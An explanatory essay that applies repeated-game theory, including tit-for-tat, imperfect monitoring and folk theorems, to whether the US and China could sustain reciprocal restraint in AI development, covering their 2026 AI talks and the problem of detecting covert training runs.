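# Observability of Defection and the Limits of Repeated-Game Cooperation in AI Development

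## Reciprocity, repeated games and the US–China talks on AI

Rivals who do not trust each other can still cooperate if they expect to meet again and each can see what the other does. One explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A side that cheats can expect the other to respond later, and the resulting loss may outweigh the gain from cheating. Scholars of international relations have long applied this idea to arms control and trade, where no court can force a state to keep its word. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China, the two leading developers, might both be better off if both accepted limits, but each has reason to fear that the other would carry on in secret. Reciprocity means making one's own restraint depend on the other side's. Whether it could work in AI depends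 largely on how quickly and reliably each country could observe a defection, which is a breach of an agreed or tacit restraint.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model has two players who each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it the name "prisoner's dilemma", with a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Four payoffs define the game:

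- the temptation T = 5, for defecting while the other player cooperates;
- the reward R = 3, for each player when both cooperate;
- the punishment P = 1, for each player when both defect;
- the sucker's payoff S = 0, for cooperating while the other player defects.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

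If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better to defect whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

In the AI case, R would be the payoff when both countries hold back, P the payoff when both race without restraint, and T the payoff for advancing while the rival keeps its word. The numbers are conventional values, not estimates for AI, and some analysts doubt that the contest has this payoff structure.

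### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, play the game a hundred times in a row, and the two men often cooperated. The game theorist John Nash remarked that rational play in a long series can differ from rational play in a single round. This is because a player in a series can base the next move on what the other has just done.

Repetition alone does not secure cooperation. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Alchian and Williams knew the length of their series and still cooperated a good deal, so real people do not always follow this reasoning. Cooperation is easier to sustain when nobody knows which round will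 be the last.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff one round later, relative to the same payoff now, including the chance that there is a later round. If a player values next round's payoff at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, and the next round has an 80 per cent chance of happening, δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the influence of expected later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

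Around 1980 Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated game, with the payoffs given above. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, won with the simplest of the 14 entries, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last observed move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, and tit-for-tat won again, even though the 62 entrants knew it had won before and could design against it. It never beat an opponent head to head, since a player who only copies can at best tie, but its total was high because it got so many different opponents to cooperate.

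The result is easy to overrate because a program's score depends on which other programs it competes against. Axelrod calculated that a milder rule, which defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it finished well down the rankings.

A firmer basis for tit-for-tat comes from calculating when a player does best by cooperating with an opponent who uses it. The player's own last move determines whether such an opponent is about to cooperate or defect. An optimal plan therefore needs only one fixed choice for each of these two positions, which leaves three plans to compare.

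*Always cooperate.* The player gets R in every round. The sum R + δR + δ²R + … equals R/(1 − δ).

*Always defect.* The player gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

*Alternate.* The player defects, takes the retaliation while cooperating, then defects again. The payoffs run T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good when

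R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ meets both conditions, so δ must be at least the larger of the two fractions, here 2/3. The totals for a few values of δ show where cooperation is at risk.

| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
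| 2/3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At δ = 0.6, a player would gain by cheating, accepting one round of punishment and cheating again, though not by abandoning cooperation for good. One round of retaliation deters this repeated cheating only if the player puts more weight on future payoffs.

Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that the injured player may prefer not to retaliate. Suppose δ is 0.9, and a player who has just defected once goes back to tit-for-tat. If the injured player retaliates, the two alternate defections, and the injured player's total from then on is 26.3. If the injured player forgives the defection, both return to cooperation and the total is 30. The injured player therefore does better by forgiving, and a rival who foresees this may doubt the threat of retaliation. A harsher rule, grim trigger, answers one defection with defection forever. It needs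 a δ of only 1/2, and the threat is credible because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. However, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

All of these results assume that each player correctly sees the other's last move before choosing the next one. In Axelrod's tournaments, the computer gave every program its opponent's last move immediately and without error. No intelligence agency learns of a rival's actions that quickly or reliably. When observation is late or unreliable, cooperation needs a δ larger than 2/3, and sometimes no δ is large enough. AI development also does not come in rounds of a fixed length. In practice, a round lasts as long as one side needs to notice what the other has done and respond.

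### What the two governments could restrain

Between the US and China, "cooperate" and "defect" have meaning only in relation to a specific restraint. Four possible restraints cover much of the range of options, and two of them rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Restraint | To cooperate | To defect | What the rival must be able to see |
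|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training models beyond today's level | Go on training one | That no such training is under way anywhere |
| Cap on training compute | Keep every run below an agreed number of FLOP | Exceed the number, or disguise one large run as several small ones | How large each run is |
| Advance declaration | Announce every large run before it starts | Start one unannounced | That a run exists, so as to check it against the announcements |
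| Incident reporting | Tell the other side about a serious accident or loss of control | Keep quiet | That an incident has happened |

A pause is the hardest commitment to observe, because the rival must be confident that no prohibited training is happening in any data centre the other country owns or could rent. The idea is no longer purely academic. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), though company leaders cannot bind either government. A cap permits training, so a busy data centre does not prove a breach, and an observer has to measure what goes on inside. Advance declaration requires less observation, because finding a single undeclared run is enough to show a breach, whatever the run's purpose. Some failures to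 report incidents would come to light by themselves, for instance when a runaway system attacks computers abroad, but an accident that stays inside one laboratory might never be discovered.

The temptation to defect is also smaller with incidents than with caps, because hiding an accident spares a government embarrassment but hardly wins it a technological lead. If the temptation were 3.5 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, the δ that tit-for-tat needs would fall from 2/3 to 1/5. These numbers are only illustrative, but the smaller temptation may help explain why two wary governments would start with incidents and leave caps for later, as the US and China roughly have.

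### Where the talks stand

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails at the time.

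Xi's state visit to Washington later that month turned the talks into a standing arrangement. The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two official texts together, and they match almost word for word. One small difference is the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

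The incident channel is less clearly specified than the comparison with the Cold War hotline might suggest. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what notice each side would owe the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Without a definition, it is hard to call a government's silence about an accident a defection. The governments may settle these points later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has mentioned protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics, Anadolu Agency reported in *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Protocols on these shared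 dangers would not oblige either country to build less.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

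The most specific claim about the Shenzhen meeting came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting includes nothing about military decisions. The scope of the understanding is also uncertain, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to a "major military operation", which is much narrower. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

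An earlier understanding was firmer. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, which Reuters quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). A written text at least fixes what each side has promised. Even so, a rival outside the chain of command would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had made a given decision.

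Public reports leave it unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Frequent meetings lengthen the shadow of the future, since each leader has something to lose at the next one. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a leader who looks no further than that date is playing a game with a known last round.

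Washington and Beijing have agreed on ways to talk and on a broad principle of human control, but not on any limit to AI development. Neither has promised the other a pause, a cap on training compute or advance notice of a large training run. Any reciprocity over development today would have to be tacit, with one government holding back on its own, watching whether the other does the same, and adjusting in response.

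That is harder than keeping an agreement, even with good observation, because the two sides have never agreed on which acts count as defection. Restraint is also easy to confuse with inability. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could buy under licence, was trying to build its own, and was probably many years behind. If he is right, an American official who sees no very large Chinese training run cannot tell whether China is holding back by choice or lacks the chips, and so cannot tell whether there is any restraint to reciprocate.

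## How delayed and unreliable detection weakens reciprocity

A government may learn of a rival's defection late, fail to learn of it at all, or see evidence of a defection that never took place. Game theorists treat all three as imperfect monitoring, in which players see only late, partial or noisy signals of each other's actions. Each of the three damages cooperation in a different way and by a different amount.

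The calculations below keep the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and make two assumptions. The first is that punishment is permanent, as under grim trigger, and starts when evidence of a defection arrives. The second is that players cannot infer a defection from their own payoffs. In the ordinary game they could, since a cooperator who gets 0 instead of 3 knows at once that the other player defected. The second assumption is fairly natural for AI, because a hidden training run may do the rival no visible harm until someone uses the resulting model. A round is now a fixed period, such as three months, so a delay can last several rounds.

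### Late detection

Suppose the other side discovers a defection after k rounds. The defector collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round after them. Cooperation is at least as good when

Suppose players cooperate until they detect a defection, then defect permanently. If detection takes k rounds, a defector earns T in each of those rounds and P in every later round, while mutual cooperation earns each player R per round. With discount factor δ, cooperation is sustainable if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2 for the payoffs used here. Because δᵏ falls as k rises, slower detection makes this condition harder to meet.

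To deter cheating, a payoff received when punishment begins must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff received when the cheating started. At δ = 0.9, the delay can be at most 6 rounds, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At δ = 0.7, it can be only 1 round, since 0.7² is 0.49. If rounds last three months, the more patient government (δ = 0.9) would still comply if its rival took a year and a half to detect cheating, while the less patient one (δ = 0.7) would cheat if detection took six months.

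The size of the temptation matters as much as patience. If T were 9 instead of 5, a government with a δ of 0.9 would comply only if discovery took no more than 2 rounds. If T were 3.5, the value used earlier for hiding an accident, the limit would be 15 rounds.

### Missed defections

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler 1964) studies the same problem among firms that agree to keep prices high. Each firm can gain by secretly offering some customers a discount, so enforcing the agreement mainly means detecting discounts. Stigler argued that when detection is slow and incomplete, the firms must either set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or confine the agreement to areas where they can enforce it. Governments have much the same options. They can agree to a mild restraint, or they can restrain only the activities they can observe.

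Stigler also showed how small chances of discovery add up. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about a discount to any one customer, it hears about at least one of n such discounts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, that probability is 63 per cent for 100 discounts and almost 100 per cent for 1,000.

In the repeated game, let q be the probability that the other side detects a defection in the round in which it happens. One round of defection gains T − R = 2. Detection costs the defector R − P = 2 in every later round, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 18 today. Cheating does not pay if 18q is at least 2. In general, cooperation needs

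(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δq(R − P).

So q must be at least 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and at least 0.43 at δ = 0.7. Dasdan (2026) proved this condition in *The Tragedy of Productivity* and showed that, if there are no false alarms and a defector can always secure at least P, no other response to shared signals sustains permanent full cooperation where this one fails. Dasdan applied the framework to AI governance but did not measure δ or the chance of detection there, so these numbers are only illustrative.

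A detection rate of 11 per cent looks easy to meet, and at that rate a persistent defector would go undetected for nine rounds on average, longer than the six-round limit for a fixed delay. The average can exceed that limit because random detection sometimes comes early, when the punishment matters most to the defector. A rival that might discover a project at any time therefore deters better than one certain to discover it on a known, distant date.

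The low figure assumes that each round brings an independent chance of discovery. That is plausible for discounts to many customers but much less so for a covert project, because a site that goes unnoticed in its first month is probably well hidden and may also go unnoticed in its tenth. Suppose instead that some covert projects are never found and that the rival finds all the others after one round. At δ = 0.9, a government would still gain by starting a covert project if more than 44 per cent of such projects were never found.

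Detection must also lead to a response. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played the repeated game with an AI chatbot or another person, in most cases after exchanging messages. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. If governments were equally reluctant, the detection rate needed at δ = 0.9 would double to 0.22.

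### False alarms

Firms in Stigler's model cannot see each other's prices, so they have to judge whether a rival is cheating from how many customers they lose. Customers also leave for innocent reasons. In one of his examples, a firm suspects a rival if the firm loses unusually many old customers and the rival gains unusually many of them, with a threshold of one standard deviation for each. This would happen by chance about one time in ten.

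Defection is easier to detect with more observations. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 could easily be bad luck, since it happens in about one in twelve fair series, but losing 400 rounds in 1,000 practically proves that the die is loaded. A cartel with hundreds of transactions can collect evidence of that kind. Frontier training runs are few, so a government monitoring them is closer to the position of a player who has seen 50 rounds, or perhaps only five.

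Now add false alarms to the repeated game. Suppose both sides watch the same signal, and in 5 per cent of rounds it shows a breach although both have complied. At δ = 0.9 the total value V of cooperating satisfies

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

where 10 is the value of permanent mutual defection. This gives V = 23.8 instead of 30, or an average of 2.38 per round instead of 3.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a cheat has less to lose and might have faced punishment anyway. An alarm now costs 0.9 × (23.8 − 10) = 12.4. If the alarm rate in a round with a defection is a, the defection adds only a − 0.05 to the risk. Deterrence therefore needs (a − 0.05) × 12.4 to be at least 2, which means an alarm rate of about 0.21, almost twice the 0.11 that was enough without false alarms. For any false-alarm rate f, the requirement with these payoffs is

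a ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f,

so every extra percentage point of false alarms calls for two more points of true ones.

| δ | Longest delay, in rounds | Lowest detection rate, no false alarms | Lowest alarm rate under defection, 5% false alarms | Average value of cooperating, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.38 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.67 |
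| 0.7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 2.79 |

Patience makes deterrence easier, but it also makes a mistaken breakdown more harmful (last column). The breakdown is permanent, and a patient player gives more weight to the long period after it.

Some signals are too unreliable to sustain cooperation at any discount factor δ. In an example from *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the bad signal appears in 10 per cent of rounds when both players cooperate and in 20 per cent when one defects. With the payoffs used here, the threat of permanent punishment could sustain cooperation only if the bad signal appeared in more than 20 per cent of rounds under defection, even if the players hardly discounted the future.

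### Punishment without a culprit

If false alarms are unavoidable, permanent punishment is wasteful. Green and Porter (1984) modeled temporary punishment in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Their firms agree to restrict output but can observe only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces and also when demand is weak. They keep to the agreement until the price drops below a trigger price, then compete normally for a fixed time before restricting output again.

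In this model, price wars break out although no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. The firms must still start a price war, because cheating would become profitable if low prices had no consequences. In one numerical example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a war in any normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. Green and Porter note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

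The gain from making punishment temporary rather than permanent can be large. If δ = 0.9, false alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds, and the signal catches half of all defections, four rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating. The average value of cooperating is 2.73, compared with 2.38 under permanent punishment.

Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that such an intricate scheme would rest on an explicit agreement, but the United States and China have not agreed on a trigger or a length of punishment. A government would also have to punish a rival it believed innocent by resuming large training runs, and then stop again. The models trained during the punishment would still exist afterward, whereas prices can return to their old level after a price war.

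Less of the joint gain is lost when evidence identifies who defected. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that suspicion has to lead to a loss for both players when a signal cannot show which one defected, but if it can, the suspected player can give something up to the other. Separate evidence on American and Chinese compliance would therefore be more useful than a general sign that someone had trained a very large model.

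### When slower reporting helps

Faster information can make cooperation harder, as Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They compared three changes: a lower interest rate (in effect, more patience), shorter periods between decisions, and shorter lags before information comes out. Under perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, more patience still helps, but when the interest rate is already low, the other two changes make cooperation harder.

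Waiting can help, as a small calculation shows. The signal again raises an alarm in 5 per cent of rounds under compliance and 50 per cent under defection. If the players judge each round separately, a punishment must reduce a player's payoff by 4.4 to cancel the gain of 2 from cheating, since cheating raises the chance of punishment by 0.45, and 0.45 × 4.4 is about 2. Compliant players are punished in 5 per cent of rounds and lose an average of 0.22 per round.

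Now suppose the players see the results only every second round and punish only if both results show an alarm. Compliant players trigger punishment with probability 0.05², or 1 in 400. A single defection raises the probability tenfold, to 1 in 40. To deter defection, the punishment must now impose a loss of about 89, but it happens so rarely that the average loss to compliant players falls to 0.11 per round.

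Only very patient players can achieve this saving. At δ = 0.9, all future cooperation is worth at most 20 more than mutual defection, so no punishment can reach 89. A punishment that large requires a δ of around 0.98. The calculation also assumes that a defection does the same harm whether the rival responds now or later, which would be wrong for a breakout that the rival has only a short time to counter. But for a slow-moving restraint, such as a limit on total computing capacity, a careful annual review might work better than reacting to every satellite image.

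### When each side sees something different

In Stigler's model each firm watches its own customers, while in Green and Porter's all firms watch one price. Economists call Green and Porter's case public monitoring. Everyone sees the same signal, so everyone knows when a punishment begins and ends. Stigler's is a case of private monitoring, in which each player has its own signal and does not know what the others have seen. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of the private case to this lack of common information.

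Intelligence on a rival's AI programme is mostly private. Suppose both governments are complying and American analysts receive a worrying report about a Chinese data centre. If Washington is confident that Beijing has every reason to comply, it should treat the report as a false alarm and do nothing. But if Washington never acts on such reports, Beijing has no reason to comply. If Washington does act, Beijing doesn't know about the report and sees an unprovoked defection.

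Theorists have found ways around the problem, but many rely on players who are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and so are willing to base their choice on a private signal. Cavounidis and colleagues show that this is fragile, because the rewards that keep a player indifferent have to match the precise value of the discount factor, δ. If a strategy must instead work for every sufficiently high δ, and the two players' signals are independent given their actions, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. No government knows its rival's discount factor precisely, and probably none knows its own precisely either.

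The two sides could share their evidence, at some risk to their sources. Sharing would remove the confusion about who has seen what, but it cannot make up for evidence that is too weak in total. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that applies to public and private signals alike, and even to signals that go only to a neutral mediator:

gain from defecting ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

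The variance is there because signals deter defection only if payoffs depend on them. Detectability measures how much a defection changes the odds of each signal. For a simple alarm it equals (a − f)²/(f(1 − f)), where a and f are again the alarm rates under defection and under compliance. An alarm that goes off in 5 per cent of compliant rounds and 50 per cent of rounds with a defection has a detectability of 4.3. If it goes off in only 10 per cent of rounds with a defection, detectability falls to 0.05. Halving the gap between the two rates cuts detectability to a quarter, and δ/(1 − δ) has to be four times as large to compensate.

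### Tit-for-tat with errors

Tit-for-tat copes badly with private errors. Suppose both players use it, and in round 2 player B mistakes A's cooperation (C) for defection (D).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Under tit-for-tat, B retaliates in round 3, A retaliates in round 4, and they keep taking turns defecting, which lowers each player's average payoff from 3 to 2.5 per round. A second error may restore cooperation or lead to constant defection by both players. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the players eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and each averages 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer errors delay this outcome but do not change the long-run average. Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a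 Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Molander's remedy is a generous version of tit-for-tat, in which a player unconditionally forgives a fraction of the defections they see. If the player forgives one in four, a feud like the one above ends after three retaliations on average. Too much forgiveness invites deliberate cheating, and the safe amount depends on δ. At δ = 0.9, a player can forgive up to about 26 per cent of defections before the other player gains by cheating. At δ = 2/3, the minimum for ordinary tit-for-tat, a player cannot safely forgive any.

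Even within that limit, a player who forgives a quarter of the time does worse against an opponent who always defects, averaging 0.75 instead of 1, while the opponent averages 2 instead of 1. Molander describes the remedy as free of the risk of exploitation. This is consistent with those payoffs because the opponent could have averaged 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing overall by defecting.

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the conflict ends after one exchange. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this strategy with generous tit-for-tat, using tournaments and theoretical analysis. Generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, and contrition restores cooperation even faster when the others have adapted.

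The noise in that comparison consists of errors in carrying out a choice. An AI equivalent would be a laboratory that exceeds a cap without its government's knowledge. The government can find out, admit the breach and accept a proportionate response. However, a government that had ordered the breach would give the same explanation, much as Stigler expected a price-cutter to blame a disobedient subordinate. Contrition does not help with a false alarm, because the accused side has complied and sees no reason to apologise.

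Communication seems to make players more tolerant when monitoring is unreliable. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) in which players saw signals of each other's moves that were correct only 90 per cent of the time. When players could exchange messages before every round, between 94 and 100 per cent of them used lenient, forgiving strategies. Students playing for small sums differ greatly from rival governments, but the finding gives some reason to value regular communication even when it carries no binding commitments.

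### Statistical tests as triggers

A government still has to decide how much evidence should count as proof. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds this decision into the players' strategy. The players agree to choose their moves at random with set probabilities. Each can see the moves but not the probabilities behind them, so no single observation proves a breach. The players keep testing whether the record fits the agreement and switch to permanent punishment once the evidence of a breach is strong enough. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping programmes, which follow an athlete's blood values over years and impose sanctions once it is sufficiently unlikely that the athlete is clean.

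Let γ be the chance that the test ever punishes a compliant player, over the whole length of the game, and τ the longest average time it needs to catch a significant deviation. In the notation used here, their condition for cooperation is

δ^τ ≥ (T − (1 − γ)R)/(T − P).

With γ = 0, this reduces to the delay condition, with the average detection time in place of k. With γ = 0.05 and the standard payoffs, the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, and the longest tolerable τ at δ = 0.9 falls from 6.6 rounds to 5.9. This loss is much smaller than in the earlier example, where the 5 per cent risk recurred every round. A stricter standard of proof lowers γ but usually takes longer to meet, which raises τ.

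Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests for cheating. The first runs continuously and limits false punishments over an infinite game, but it covers only players who cheat in the same way throughout. It would not cover a state that complied for years and then attempted a breakout. The second examines the record in fixed blocks and handles any pattern of cheating, but gives no overall limit on false punishments. Both ignore very small deviations, which is sensible because a run slightly over a cap gains little. They also assume that all players test the same public record, which two governments would first have to create.

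### What folk theorems promise

The folk theorems are the best-known general results on repeated games. In their basic form, any feasible outcome that gives every player at least as much as punishment would can be an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. Capitaine and colleagues trace how theorists extended this result from perfect monitoring to public signals that can distinguish one player's deviations from another's, and then to private signals, which required much more elaborate constructions. Imperfect monitoring therefore does not rule out cooperation in principle.

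The theorems show that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the same games, and the theorems do not explain how players would move from it to cooperation. The standard versions also hold signal quality fixed and let patience rise without limit. Real governments have limited patience, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's result implies that if detectability is low enough relative to that patience, no equilibrium does much better than one-shot play.

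Folk theorems also assume that the same game continues after every move, so a side that has been cheated can still punish the other. If a secret lead in AI were large enough to prevent the rival from retaliating, there would be no later round in which to punish the cheating, however patient both sides were.

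## Whether one hidden defection could end the game

The argument that a secret lead in AI could end the repeated game has four steps:

1. Reciprocity needs later rounds in which the injured side can punish the defector.
2. A decisive lead would take away the injured side's power to punish.
3. Advanced AI may give such a lead to whoever develops it first.
4. The shadow of the future may therefore vanish when both sides need it most, as the largest prize comes within reach.

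Suppose, with the payoffs used so far, that a secret project has a probability w of producing a decisive lead, after which the defector gets T = 5 in every round. If the project fails, the other side finds out after one round and defects permanently. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14 + 36w, so a government gains by cheating if w is above 44 per cent. If the lead were worth 20 per round instead of 5, the threshold would be only 9 per cent. Raising δ to 0.99 would increase that threshold only to 10 per cent, because a more patient government gives more weight both to future punishment and to the permanent gains from a lead.

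### Why arms agreements are more fragile than trade agreements

Political scientists studied a milder form of this problem during the Cold War. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, compared trade, where rival states cooperate a good deal, with security, where they cooperate much less. Tit-for-tat is stable only if retaliation is prompt, and a country that loses sales to an unfair tariff can soon impose one of its own. Conditions are best for cooperation when a state loses little by being cheated but would lose a lot over time if cooperation broke down, which Lipson thought was more common in economic affairs. He also observed that the superpowers most needed arms cooperation as their fear of a pre-emptive strike grew, but that this fear had made it harder to achieve.

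Lipson took those conditions from Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), which used the prisoner's dilemma to show that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little when others exploit them. A decisive lead in AI would make cooperation less likely, because it would raise the temptation T and make the sucker's payoff S disastrous.

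Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the contrast to the constraints states face, not to different preferences in trade and security. If war is too damaging to be a real option, a state can accept a deal that benefits its partner more. If the partner could turn its larger gain into force, the same deal becomes dangerous and cooperation fails. On this reasoning, Washington could accept a Chinese lead in AI that only made Chinese firms richer, but not one that China could use to coerce it.

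Powell (2004) proved that large, rapid shifts in relative power can make every equilibrium of a game inefficient, meaning the players waste some of what they could have shared. He measured a player's power by the worst payoff its opponents can force on it. A sudden lead in AI would lower that payoff for the country left behind, and promises made before the shift might no longer bind the country ahead.

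### Advantages that carry over

In the standard repeated game, every round starts from the same position. But weapons and knowledge accumulate, so a defection can change all the rounds that follow. *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) starts from the observation that states deal with each other repeatedly, which in theory should favour cooperation, yet lasting disarmed peace is rare and arms races and wars recur. It explains these cycles with a model that combines growing military capabilities with the constraints that effective diplomacy imposes.

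In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also affect how they settle other disputes. In an earlier model by Fearon, an unexpected move carries a greater risk of war the earlier in the arms race it occurs, which is contrary to the usual worry about the end of an AI race.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, built a model closer to AI. Two countries accumulate knowledge at an uncertain pace, some discoveries harm both of them, and the first to pass a threshold gains a large advantage. The leader can offer to share some of its technology if the other country gives up the most dangerous research. Ongoing payments to the laggard would fail because the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse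 the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its word by resuming the race. Stafford and Trager found that such deals can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

In their model, when the rewards of being first are high, the two countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

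### Whether AI could give a decisive lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For the advantage to be decisive, they argue, the leap in military capability must be extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing side could still threaten unacceptable damage.

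They think a slow, steady lead is unlikely to become decisive. The losing side would see the outcome coming and could interfere, and gradual advances tend to spread across borders, so a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier. If they are right, leads erode and the repeated game continues. However, a secret project's methods probably spread more slowly than a commercial product's, so diffusion offers less protection against a hidden defection than against an open lead.

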